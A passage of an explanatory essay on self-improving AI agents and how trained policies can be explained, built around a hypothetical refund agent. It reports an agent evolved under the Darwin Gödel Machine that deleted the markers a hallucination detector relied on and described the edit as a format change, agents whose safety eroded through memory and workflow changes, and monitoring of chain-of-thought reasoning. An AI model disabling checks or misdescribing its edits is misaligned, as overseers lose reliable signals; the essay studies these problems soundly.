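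These faults affect the two scores more than the difference between them, because both agents used the same model on the same kind of problem. A bigger concern is that the search selected winners by their scores on these tasks. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran the winner on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages that the search had not used. It scored 28.9%, about twice the starting agent's 14.2%. An agent evolved on Polyglot gained much less when they moved it to SWE-bench Verified, where it scored 24.5% against the starting agent's 20.0%. The improvements are real, but some are specific to the benchmark that produced them.

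### Changing the procedure that proposes changes

The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change one step of its own process, the human-written prompt used to get the next improvement from a model. In that prompt, the model is given the agent's code, the log of one of its attempts and the benchmark's hidden tests, and told to propose a single plan that would make the agent better at coding in general. This worked because editing an agent is a coding task, so an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at editing agents. The same reasoning fails for a refund agent, which could become excellent at handling complaints without getting better at rewriting its own program.

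In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that step editable too. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites the program, including its own code. The meta agent's initial instruction is just to modify any part of the code. The results below come from the version of the paper dated 3 November 2026.

In the main experiment, hyperagents had to predict whether a machine-learning conference had accepted a paper and, in the same run, write reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot. After 100 iterations, their median accuracy on new papers was 71%, compared with 63% for an existing AI reviewer. The starting agent had scored zero only because its answers were in the wrong format, so some of the gain came from learning the correct format. A Darwin Gödel Machine whose improvement prompt the researchers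 had rewritten for these tasks reached 59%, but with five runs of each system, the difference between it and the hyperagents was not statistically significant.

In the robot task, several steps separate people from the robot's behaviour. People write the first version of the hyperagent and decide how to score the robot's performance. The search rewrites the hyperagent, the hyperagent writes a reward function, and reinforcement learning uses that function to train a policy. During the search, the task was to make the robot walk forward. In the final test, the hyperagents had to write a reward for raising the robot's body as high as possible, and their rewards nearly always taught it to jump. Rewards from the customised Darwin Gödel Machine's agents often taught it only to stand tall.

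The meta agents also changed how they worked. Some built a tool to track scores across versions and a memory to store notes on what had gone wrong. According to one note, a recent version had accepted 94% of the papers because an earlier correction had gone too far. A later note describes stricter grounds for rejection that should lower the acceptance rate.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether these working habits were useful elsewhere by moving parts of the evolved hyperagents to a new task, grading answers to Olympiad maths problems. With an evolved meta agent and the original task agent, 50 iterations raised accuracy from zero to 62%. With an evolved task agent and the original meta agent, the gain was only 10 percentage points. So nearly all of the benefit came from the improvement procedure that the search had produced. The advantage may not last, however. After 200 iterations, hyperagents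 that started from scratch reached 61% and those with the head start reached 64%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues say they have not shown improvement that speeds itself up or continues without limit.

### What people still fix

These systems leave less and less of the harness to people, but people still set a good deal of what determines the outcome.

| | Meta Agent Search (2024) | Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) | Hyperagents (2026) |
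|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Task | Fixed sets of questions | Fixed coding benchmarks | Fixed sets of tasks in each subject |
| Score | Accuracy, or a similar measure | Share of coding tasks solved | A fixed measure for each subject |
| Selection rule | No parent to select; the meta agent sees the whole archive | Fixed; favours high scores and few offspring | Fixed in the main experiments, editable in a preliminary one |
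| Improvement procedure | Fixed | Partly editable; the agent that makes the edit evolves, but the prompt that requests it does not | Editable |

Every fixed entry is a decision that a person made and could be asked to defend. Some of them are easy to overlook. The selection rule in *Hyperagents*, which closely resembles the one in the Darwin Gödel Machine, gives each agent a weight:

weight = 1/(1 + e^(−10(a − m))) × 1/(1 + n)

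Here a is the agent's score, m is the average of the three best scores in the archive, and n is the number of working offspring the agent already has. An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its weight.

Suppose the three best agents score 0.50, 0.45 and 0.40, so that m is 0.45. The leader has four offspring, so its weight is 0.62 × 1/5, or about 0.12. The agent in third place has none, so its weight is 0.38 × 1, or 0.38, and it is about three times as likely as the leader to become the next parent. Zhang and colleagues chose the 10 in the formula and the penalty for having offspring. With other choices, different agents would have become parents, and the final agent might have worked quite differently. These technical settings affect conduct without describing it, as the discount factor of a video service does.

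### Whether people can read the result

Hu and colleagues argue that searching in code is good for safety because code is often readable, so engineers can debug an agent and see how its steps fit together. They also suggest that automated design could make agents easier to control and audit, because it produces explicit workflows.

In their 2025 paper, Zhang and colleagues warn that programs that repeatedly edit themselves could develop "increasingly complex and uninterpretable internal logic", which would make oversight harder. *Hyperagents* adds that self-modifying systems may come to change far faster than people can audit or interpret them. El and colleagues also consider such systems difficult to audit before deployment.

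The optimistic claim and the warnings could both be right, because the claim is mostly about a single program and the warnings are about what happens after many edits. The shop's four thousand hand-written rules also became too tangled to follow, but that took fifteen years, and an automated search could reach the same state in weeks.

It hasn't obviously happened yet. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced 80 versions in about two weeks, fewer than six a day, and a diligent engineer could read that many edits. The warnings are forecasts about larger and faster systems. Researchers could test them by checking whether engineers can predict an early version's behaviour from its code better than they can a late version's.

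Even readable code can have misleading descriptions. Hu and colleagues renamed one of their best agents because the meta agent had given it a confusing name. A more serious example comes from an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues applied the Darwin Gödel Machine to a safety problem.

### The hallucination experiment

When Claude 3.5 Sonnet was given a very long history of work, it sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without using the tool. In one case it reported that six software tests had passed when it had never run them. Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to evolve agents that would stop doing this.

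To detect invented tool use, Zhang and colleagues had the agent's program add markers to the record whenever it really used a tool. A model imitating the record would tend to copy the markers into its own text, where a checking program could find them. An agent got up to one point for avoiding such imitations and up to one more for using tools whenever it called the model, for a maximum of 2.0. They tested each agent on only three tasks and ran the search for 150 iterations.

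One version reached 2.0 after two edits. It had removed the markers from the record, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The model could still invent tool results, but with no markers to copy, those results contained nothing that the checking program could recognise. This is reward hacking by editing the agent's own program. Comments in the new code present the change as a switch to a more structured format.

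Another version scored 1.67 without interfering with the detector. It used the records of tool use, which its ancestors had improved, to remove from the output reports of tools that the program had never run. The model might still generate such reports, and Zhang and colleagues regard the method as a partial solution.

A person choosing by score alone would have picked the version that disabled the detector. Its code was readable and the crucial edit was short, but a reader would have to know how the detector worked to see why the edit mattered, and nothing in the comments indicated why. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking program from the agents while the agents edited themselves, and they report that this kind of cheating was more common when the program wasn't hidden. Hiding it was evidently not enough, because the agent could still reach the evidence the program relied on.

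The shop could run into the same problem if it scores its refund agent by counting logged complaints and the agent can edit the code that logs them. A version of the agent that stops logging some complaints would look like an improvement, and the shop would no longer have the records it needs to find out otherwise.

### Safety lost as agents improve

An agent can also become less safe even when nothing in the search rewards unsafe behaviour. Shao and colleagues measured this effect, which they call misevolution, in 2025 for changes to an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow.

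The largest effect involved memory. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model, worked through SWE-bench Verified three times and wrote down strategies from its experience. Shao and colleagues then gave it requests for harmful software, with and without those strategies in its prompt. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% without the strategies to 54.4% with them, and the share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The model's weights were the same in both cases. Some of the change may have come from filling the prompt with material about coding, whatever the strategies said, but the agent's safety still depended on notes it had not written with safety in mind.

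The experiments behind the over-generous refund agent used a different kind of memory. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases, each with a history in which one kind of response had earned good feedback. In one case, a medical agent that had succeeded by reassuring people then recommended deep breathing to a user who had been shot. The seven models tested put the habit that had worked before ahead of the user's or the company's interests in an average of 71.8% of responses. The rate was zero when the models had no memory.

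The researchers had chosen those histories themselves, so they also let one service agent build its own memory over 100 simulated conversations. Every ten rounds, they gave it ten test requests. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly got much worse. The logs showed that the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. A single simulation can't show how common this is, but it does show that a test at round 50 may reveal little about an agent's behaviour at round 60.

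Changing the model's weights had a more gradual effect. Shao and colleagues tested models that had trained on coding problems they had generated themselves. Safety scores fell in every case, although the training material contained nothing overtly harmful. When the researchers repeated the training for 200 steps and tested the models every ten, the decline was fairly steady. A computer-use agent also became less cautious after practising on tasks related to its own failures. It had previously avoided phishing websites and refused harmful instructions, but after the training it clicked on the sites and carried out the instructions.

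To test tool reuse, the researchers gave agents a harmless task that might lead them to write a tool, then a similar task with a security trap. In one pair, the agent first unpacks an ordinary archive file and later receives one that might overwrite important system files. Across eight models and 25 pairs, agents behaved unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. GPT-4o had the highest rate, at 76%. These figures do not isolate the effect of reuse, because a model might write equally insecure code without an earlier tool to reuse. The agents were also poor at vetting other people's tools. When Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects, even the most cautious of six models rejected them only 7.28% of the time.

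The workflow result is the most relevant to the argument about readability. An automated search spent 20 iterations improving the steps an agent used to solve programming problems. The winning design was easy to understand: it generated three solutions independently and had a model combine or choose between them. Yet the agent's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. Shao and colleagues found that the selection step tended to pick the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request was often the most dangerous one. Anyone could have read the design and approved it, because the problem appeared only when somebody tested it on requests that the search had not covered.

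Simple countermeasures helped, but not enough. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. Adding a safety instruction to the selection step raised the workflow's refusal rate to 13.1%. Asking agents to check outside software for safety worked much better. It raised one model's refusal rate from 7.28% to 69.0%, but the model still let nearly a third of the malicious code through.

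These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and current models may well hold up better, but the underlying problem doesn't depend on a particular model. The scores that drove the changes measured success at the task but not safety, so an agent could become less safe without lowering its score. Somebody chose those scores, and it would be fair to ask a shop that did the same why it left safety out.

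### How far these methods are in use

Most of the evidence so far comes from research code running in isolated test environments. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes self-improving agents as now moving from research prototypes to deployed systems, which is a claim about the trend rather than the number of products.

In *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) name two open-source frameworks, OpenClaw and Hermes, that already let agents change themselves. They call an agent self-evolving only if some measure of success guides the changes, the changes last beyond a single session, and the agent decides when and what to change without human approval at each step. An agent that only saves every conversation doesn't qualify, nor does one whose owner approves each edit. A company could therefore use automated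 design extensively and still have a person answerable for every change.

Cost may also limit adoption. El and colleagues compared the cost per correct answer of automatically designed agents, including the cost of the search, with that of hand-made ones. On two of their four tests, the search paid for itself only after about 15,000 questions, and on the other two it never did. A shop with thousands of refund requests a week would pass 15,000 quickly, but a small business might not. The calculation depends on the prices and abilities of the models at the time, and the best harness also changes with the model. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 needed an elaborate feedback mechanism, while more capable models did better with a simpler one.

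AI companies are also using their models to help develop new models, which goes beyond redesigning a harness. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. That figure is for August 2026, up from under 1% in February, and comes from what Anthropic calls its R&D Automation Index. Anthropic produced the figure itself and notes that its own models made the ratings, so the index could change if those models rated the same work differently. "Leads" also includes work that Claude does under human supervision. The index therefore doesn't measure how much of the next model nobody at Anthropic reviewed, and an outsider would need to know that to judge whether people there could still explain the model.

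## How far a trained policy can be explained

Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), distinguishes three sources of opacity. The first is secrecy, when a company refuses to show anyone how its software decides. The second is lack of technical expertise, when people are shown everything but don't have the training to read it. The third is the scale of machine learning, which brings with it a mismatch between mathematical optimisation and the way people reason, so even an expert with full access may be unable to follow how the software works.

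Training an agent, rather than writing its rules by hand, adds little to the problem of secrecy. A shop that automates refunds can hide four thousand hand-written rules as easily as a network's weights, and a court can order it to hand over either. Training adds somewhat to the problem of expertise, since a programmer who can trace a refused refund through ordinary code needs different training to analyse a network. It adds most to the problem of scale, because a single weight, unlike a hand-written rule, means nothing by itself. A customer's lawyer may obtain the weights by court order and hire an expert to analyse them, but still won't get a reason for the refusal from them.

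### Reasons that lie in the future

A model that screens loan applications receives one application and returns one score, so an explanation has to connect one input with one output. An agent's action, however, may make sense only given what happens many steps later. For example, the refund agent might ask a customer for a photograph of her headphones, although the request itself earns no reward. The agent may ask because a photograph helps it settle the case, or because many customers give up at that point and never complain again. Finding out which requires knowing what usually follows the request.

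Many reinforcement learners use a Q-function, Q(s, a), which estimates the discounted return the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and follows its policy from then on. The agent takes the available action with the highest Q-value. That value is therefore the immediate reason for the action, but it doesn't show when the agent expects rewards or how large each will be. With a discount factor of 0.9, a Q-value of 9 could stand for a reward of 10 one step away or about 26 ten steps away. Ruggeri, Russo and Inam (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, see this loss of timing as a key obstacle to explaining sequences of decisions.

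One remedy is to have the agent predict the reward at each future step separately, as *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) proposes. The paper reports that agents for Atari video games lost little performance when retrained this way. The refund shop could then see how soon after the request for a photograph the agent expects its point. Timing alone wouldn't be conclusive, though, because a conversation also closes when the customer gives up.

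Explaining an agent built on a language model also involves explaining its plans, tools and memory. *Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) surveys research published between 2017 and 2025 and concludes that existing explanation methods mostly cover isolated steps and can't trace accountability through a whole run.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map is a picture of the agent's input in which the brighter regions had more influence on its output. To make one, a program can alter one region at a time, for instance by blurring it, and measure how much the output changes:

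saliency of region i = |output for the original image − output for the image with region i altered|

A saliency map shows which parts of the screen influenced an agent's action, but people have to infer why. In Breakout, a player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. According to a well-known account, agents trained on this game learn to dig a tunnel through the bricks so that the ball can hit the upper layers. If the tunnel is bright on the map, it influenced the agent's action, but this doesn't establish that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels.

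Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) tested conclusions of this kind in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, using versions of the games in which they could change the situation, such as the position of the bricks, and not just the pixels. If the agent had learned to aim at tunnels, the tunnel should be bright on the map wherever it is. But when they moved the bricks to the left, the tunnel became less bright, and moving the ball and paddle left too did not restore the original pattern. The brightness depended heavily on location, so the map was poor evidence that the agent had learned a general concept of a tunnel.

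Their next test used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, in which the displayed score was often as bright on the maps as the player's figure. The researchers changed the score display in four ways, such as fixing it at one number or replacing it with random ones, and ran each version 50 times. The agent's play got worse by different amounts, while the maps stayed much the same. Across the four changes, the correlation between the change in brightness and the change in reward was between 0.04 and 0.27. The maps correctly showed that the score display influenced the agent, but they did not show which changes would harm its play most.

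In Amidar, enemies also seemed to people watching the maps to light up as they approached the player. Over 1,000 frames, Atrey and colleagues found at best a weak relationship between an enemy's distance and its brightness, and moving the enemies barely changed their brightness.

These experiments show that a plausible reading of a saliency map can be wrong, but they can't show how often, because they cover only two games and agents trained by one method. Atrey and colleagues also found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence, only three of which had any further experimental support. They recommend using the maps to form hypotheses and then testing them by experiment. If a map of the refund agent's input highlights "34 days", an engineer should change the number to 29 and see whether the agent still refuses.

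### Copying the policy into a decision tree

An engineer can also replace the network with something easier to check, such as a decision tree. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the input, such as whether an order is more than 33 days old, that ends in an action. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) presents VIPER, an algorithm that trains a tree to imitate a network.

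In the first round, the network acts in the environment while the program records each situation and the network's choice. The program then fits a tree to these records. In each later round, the latest tree acts, and the program records what the network would have done in each situation the tree reaches. It adds these records to the earlier ones and fits a new tree. After the last round, it keeps the tree that performs best. The tree has to act in the later rounds because its mistakes lead to situations the network would seldom reach, and it needs examples of how to recover from them.

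A small tree can't copy everything, so VIPER concentrates on situations where a mistake is expensive. It gives each situation this weight:

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

VIPER draws its training examples in proportion to a weight, V(s) − min Q(s, a), where V(s) is the return from following the network's policy and min Q(s, a) is the return from taking the worst available action first. Suppose a cart has to keep a pole balanced. If the pole is about to fall, the right push may lead to a return of 100 and the wrong one to 0, for a weight of 100. If the pole is upright, the returns might be 100 and 98, for a weight of 2. The first situation would then appear 50 times as often as the second in the training examples.

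On the video game Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes that won every point, as the network did. An older imitation method that ignores how serious each mistake is needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. *MAVIPER* (2022) extends VIPER to several agents that act together.

Formal verification proves that a statement holds for every possible input in some range, whereas testing covers only the inputs somebody tried. Verifying a decision tree is much easier than verifying a neural network, because each path through the tree consists of a few simple inequalities. Bastani and colleagues measured how far the input in a Pong situation could vary without changing the tree's action. The calculation took less than three seconds for each of five situations. A comparable calculation for a neural network took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the situations and did not finish within an hour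 for the fifth.

Bastani and colleagues also built a simplified Pong, with a wall in place of the opponent, and extracted a tree of 31 nodes that played it perfectly in testing. They then used the verification program and found that the tree could still lose when the ball started near the edge of the screen, because the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it. They added a node for that case and proved that the corrected tree never loses, provided that the ball starts in the upper half of the screen and has a certain minimum vertical speed. For the cart and pole, they used a simplified version of the physics to prove that the pole stays up for ten time steps.

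A proof about the tree does not carry over to the network it imitates. The tree's losing case in simplified Pong did not affect the original network, and Bastani and colleagues had no way of knowing whether the network had other losing cases. If the refund shop wanted a proof that its agent never refuses to refund an order less than 30 days old, it would therefore have to use the tree itself as the agent. It would also have to describe each refund request in numbers, as the researchers did when they gave the Pong tree positions and speeds instead of the picture on the screen. An order's age and price are easy to express as numbers, but the text of a complaint is not.

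A tree can also be hard to understand. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that people can always trace the rules behind a choice in a VIPER tree, but can't work through a deep tree themselves. VIPER needed a tree of 9,757 nodes to control a simulated running robot, and the tree scored slightly less than the network (4,014 against 4,189). Some trees may be larger than necessary, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER does not find the best trade-off between size and performance.

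A tree's size matters less to the woman with the headphones than to an auditor. Bastani and colleagues compared tree sizes on Pong by limiting the trees to between 4 and 16 levels of questions, so even the deepest reached a decision after at most 16 answers. The woman's lawyer could read a path that long in a few minutes. An auditor who wants to know whether the shop treats new customers fairly in general would have to study hundreds of paths.

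### Policies learned as programs

A policy can also be a short program from the start. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma et al., 2018) describes a search for such programs in a small purpose-built language, guided by a trained network. Such a program is the entire policy, unlike the harness code discussed earlier, which leaves the difficult decisions to a language model.

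Suppose that the search gives the shop this rule:

refuse if days since purchase > 30 + 2 × number of past orders

The woman bought the headphones 34 days ago and has one past order, so her limit is 32 days and the agent refuses. With two past orders, her limit would have been 34 days and she would have got her money back. The lawyer can work this out in a minute and object that the shop is treating new customers worse than returning ones.

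Making a policy readable in this way reduces its performance somewhat, though it is hard to say by how much. Bastani and colleagues say that neural networks outperform these programs even at balancing the pole on the cart, a problem that a tree with a single question can solve. They give no figure, and they were promoting a rival method. In Verma and colleagues' own tests in a car-racing simulator, the programs drove more smoothly than the network and coped better with unfamiliar tracks, but were slower per lap.

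The loss depends partly on the language the search writes its programs in. If the shop's language has no term for the number of past orders, the search can't produce the rule above. Some later methods don't need a network to imitate, but *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* notes that they need either carefully designed building blocks or a language model to explain what they have learned.

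### Splitting the reward into parts

Reward decomposition keeps the neural network but makes it account separately for the things it is trying to achieve. In 2019, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, proposed it as a way to explain decisions. Designers divide the reward into components with a plain meaning, and the agent learns a Q-function for each. The overall Q-value is their sum:

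Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₙ(s, a)

Take a delivery robot at a fork in the road, with one component for speed and one for safety.

| | Speed | Safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 6 | −1 | 5 |
| Right | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Left minus right | +3 | −2 | +1 |

The robot goes left because left scores 5 and right scores 4. Left scores 3 more than right on speed, which outweighs scoring 2 less on safety. Someone who thinks safety should count for more now has a specific number to dispute. If the robot's later behaviour stayed the same, doubling the safety reward would reverse the decision, since right would then score 5 and left 4.

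Real reward functions may have many more components. A system for the computer game Dota 2 used over ten, and a chart with ten bars for every action is hard to take in. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a minimal sufficient explanation, which contains the smallest set of advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. Suppose an action has advantages of 5, 2 and 1 over the alternative, and disadvantages of 3 and 1.5. The disadvantages add up to 4.5, so the advantage of 5 outweighs them by itself, and the explanation can omit the other two.

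The components are useful only if they describe what the agent will really do, and some learning methods produce components that don't. HRA, an earlier method, trains each component as if that component alone determined all future actions. Juozapaitis and colleagues tried it in a small grid world with gold bars and a treasure chest, where reaching the treasure ends the game. An HRA agent standing directly below the treasure walked into a wall and stayed there until time ran out. HRA does not require the components to be based on compatible plans. The gold component assigned a high value to staying in the game because it was trained as if the agent would collect the gold next, while the treasure component was trained as if the agent would collect the treasure.

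Their own method updates every component using the action that the whole agent would choose. They prove that the components converge to the correct values when the agent stores a separate value for each situation and action. For neural networks, they have experiments but no proof. In the grid world, which was small enough for them to calculate the true values, the errors came close to zero.

The shop's reward already has two components, closed conversations and money paid out. Suppose that refusing the woman has a value of 0.6 for closing the conversation and 0 for payments, while refunding her has 0.9 and −0.5. Refusing then totals 0.6 and refunding 0.4, so the agent refuses. An ombudsman could see from these values that the agent predicted more trouble from a refusal but chose it because it was cheaper. The ombudsman could not see why the agent predicted 0.6 for this customer. If the reason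 is that she has few past orders, that information is still somewhere in the weights.

The method also works only if people can divide the reward into meaningful parts. When a second network scores the answers, as in OpenAI's training for the Nerdy personality, the reward may be a single number with no named parts.

### Whether explanations help people

Explanations that satisfy researchers may be no use to anyone else. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested saliency maps and reward decomposition in a controlled study of 124 people at a university, none of whom had taken an AI course. Participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game, repeatedly choosing one of four objects to attack. One group saw only the game. The others also saw saliency maps, bars for six types of reward, or both. Before each of 14 decisions, participants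 predicted what the agent would do, then saw its choice and any explanation. At the end, they described how the agent worked.

The group that saw both saliency maps and reward bars gave significantly better descriptions than the group that saw neither (p = 0.005). Reward bars improved descriptions more clearly than saliency maps did, but the marking scheme may have favoured them, because a quarter of the basic marks were for saying that the agent was maximising its score, which is fairly obvious from a chart of expected rewards.

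The predictions were less encouraging. Accuracy varied greatly between decisions, and no group improved as it saw more explanations. On three of the decisions, the group with both kinds of explanation did worst and the group with neither did best. On one of these, people with no explanation guessed correctly that the agent would attack the weakest enemy, while some of those with both tried to take every map and bar into account. The group with both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. When the agent did something counterintuitive, no group did better than random guessing.

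The explanations helped people describe the agent but, on the whole, did not help them predict what it would do. This casts some doubt on the hope that an explanation will tell a customer what would have changed the answer. The game was artificial, and 14 decisions may be too few to learn from, so a longer study of a more familiar task might give better results.

The study also provides some evidence that explanations can help people find faults. Eight participants, all of whom had seen reward bars, noticed that the agent greatly overestimated the danger of harming its own side. The learning method caused this fault by calculating values as if the agent would keep making the random moves it had made in training. People who saw only the game had little chance of noticing the fault, because the trained agent attacked its own side only when it had no other option.

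*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) combines reward decomposition with a summary of the agent's behaviour in important situations. In its two user studies, the decomposition was more useful than the summary for identifying what an agent prioritises. Developers may benefit from decomposition more than customers do. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* uses separate values for each reward component to diagnose why learning has failed and to redesign the agent. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states that explanations based on rewards may help laypeople understand an agent, but that further steps are needed before anyone can act on them.

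More recent surveys do little to fill the gap. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) groups methods by what they explain. Among those that describe expected outcomes, it counts 16 works on future states and 10 on future rewards, but these counts don't show whether the methods help anyone. Raza and colleagues did no user studies for their 2026 survey and list them as future work.

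### Explaining a model or building a simpler one

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people should not rely on after-the-fact explanations when a decision matters. If an explanation agreed with the model in every case, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that is simpler than the model must therefore be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong about one decision in ten, and the person affected can't tell whether their decision is one of those.

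Rudin also disputes the assumption that an interpretable model has to be less accurate. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Rudin and her colleagues found that a few rules based on age, sex and number of previous offences predicted arrests about as accurately as COMPAS did. She suggests that when many different models fit the same data about equally well, there is a good chance that at least one is simple. Companies have little incentive to look for a simple model, since it is difficult to charge for a few rules that anybody could copy.

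This argument is strongest for data that already has meaningful columns, such as age or number of offences. Critics reply that images and free text don't have such columns. The evidence on agents supports both sides. VIPER's small trees lost no performance on Pong, but only after someone had converted the screen into positions and speeds, and the tree for the running robot needed almost ten thousand nodes. Rudin has helped develop image classifiers that justify their answers by comparison with typical examples, so she does not think interpretable models have to be tables of rules.

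Other critics doubt that a simple form guarantees understanding. Zachary Lipton, in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), points out that a huge decision tree may be no easier to follow than a compact neural network. Even a model that people do understand can give them false confidence. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. Participants who could see the workings of a simple model were better at predicting its estimates but worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to deal with.

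Not every after-the-fact explanation is an approximation. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell propose telling people what change would have led to a different decision. If the shop reruns the case with an order 29 days old and the agent grants the refund, that result is a fact about the agent itself. The explanation is incomplete, because other changes might also have worked, but Rudin's objection about imperfect copies doesn't apply to it. The objection doesn't apply to reward decomposition either, because the agent chooses by adding up the components. It applies fully to a tree that the shop shows to customers while the network still makes the decisions.

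For the refund agent, Rudin's advice seems mostly right. The shop could use a language model to read complaints and a short program to decide who gets a refund. Anyone could inspect the program, and it might perform just as well, because the decision depends largely on dates, prices and past orders. But if the language model misreads a complaint, the program will act on the error, and somebody will still have to explain the misreading.

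### What the inside of a language model shows

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out which computations inside a network produce its behaviour. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a second network to imitate its internal calculations using a large number of "features", many of which correspond to an idea that people can name. They could then graph which features were active for a given prompt and how those features affected each other and the answer.

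One prompt was a request for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Texas leading to the answer "Austin", which suggested that the model had identified the state as an intermediate step. The researchers tested this by replacing the activity for Texas with activity for California, and the output changed to "Sacramento". Atrey and colleagues recommend similar experiments, but ones that change the model's surroundings rather than its internal activity. The test gives much better evidence about a particular answer than a saliency map does, because the researchers predicted the effect of an intervention and then observed it.

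But the method often fails. The researchers said it gave them a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published were successes. Even in those successes, it captured only part of the computation. A person needed several hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words. These figures are from March 2025, and the tools may have improved since. But a refund conversation that includes the shop's policy, the customer's order history and several tool results can run to thousands of words.

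Researchers may have more success finding a general tendency than explaining a single decision. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit known biases of the systems that score language models' answers. Four teams who had not been told this objective then tried to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts and read its replies, failed. Four teams are too few for a firm conclusion, and the successful ones could search the training data as well as look inside the model. The result still suggests that an outside investigator may learn much less from talking to an agent than from inspecting it.

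Training data can also help to explain individual answers. The scoring network, or reward model, that many companies use to train language models learns from comparisons, in which a person sees two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) explains a reply by looking for comparisons that resemble it. In the simplest case, the reward is a weighted sum of the reply's features:

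r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y is the reply, φ lists the reply's features as numbers and θ holds the reward model's learned weights. For each comparison, the method subtracts the features of the rejected reply from those of the preferred one. If the difference is close to the features of the new reply, that reply should have a high reward, and the comparison helps to explain why.

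For the refund shop, such an explanation might point to a few cases in which reviewers preferred a firm refusal to a vague apology. That would help accountability by connecting the agent's behaviour to choices that people made and could defend. But even the closest comparison may be a poor match, so the paper also considers combinations of comparisons, and finds that many different combinations can fit the same reply. The explanation would also cover only the reply's score, and the agent could have produced the reply for some other reason, such as an instruction in its prompt.

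A simple experiment is still the most reliable thing the shop can offer the woman with the headphones. An engineer can run the same agent on her case a hundred times, then another hundred times with the order's age changed to 29 days, and compare how often it refuses. The result would show her whether the five days made a difference, but not what happened inside the model.

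## Whether an agent's stated reasoning shows why it acted

The methods covered so far try to extract reasons from networks that mostly work without language. Extraction seems unnecessary for a refund agent built on a language model, because the agent can write out its reasoning. Before refusing the woman with the headphones, it might write that the order is 34 days old, that the shop's limit is 30 days and that a voucher would cost money without settling the complaint. Her lawyer could read this chain of thought in under a minute.

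In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and many other organisations argue for using an agent's written reasoning as a safeguard (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025). An automated monitor would read the reasoning and flag anything suspicious, so that the developer could block the action or look into it. This has worked in practice, because models that exploit flaws in their reward have often written phrases such as "Let's hack" in their reasoning.

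An agent's stated reasoning may show why it acted, partly because models need to write to solve hard problems. A language model produces text in small pieces, making one pass through a fixed number of layers for each piece. A result from a late layer can reach an early layer only if the model writes it down and reads it back. A long enough series of steps, such as planning a complicated cyberattack, therefore has to go through the text. Korbak and colleagues add that models often write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. They consider this habit a less robust reason, because training could change it.

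Refusing a refund needs very little reasoning. A model can compare 34 with 30 without writing anything, so anything it writes about the headphones is written out of habit. The argument from necessity therefore applies much better to elaborate schemes than to the short, routine decisions that most customers complain about.

### Faithful accounts and useful ones

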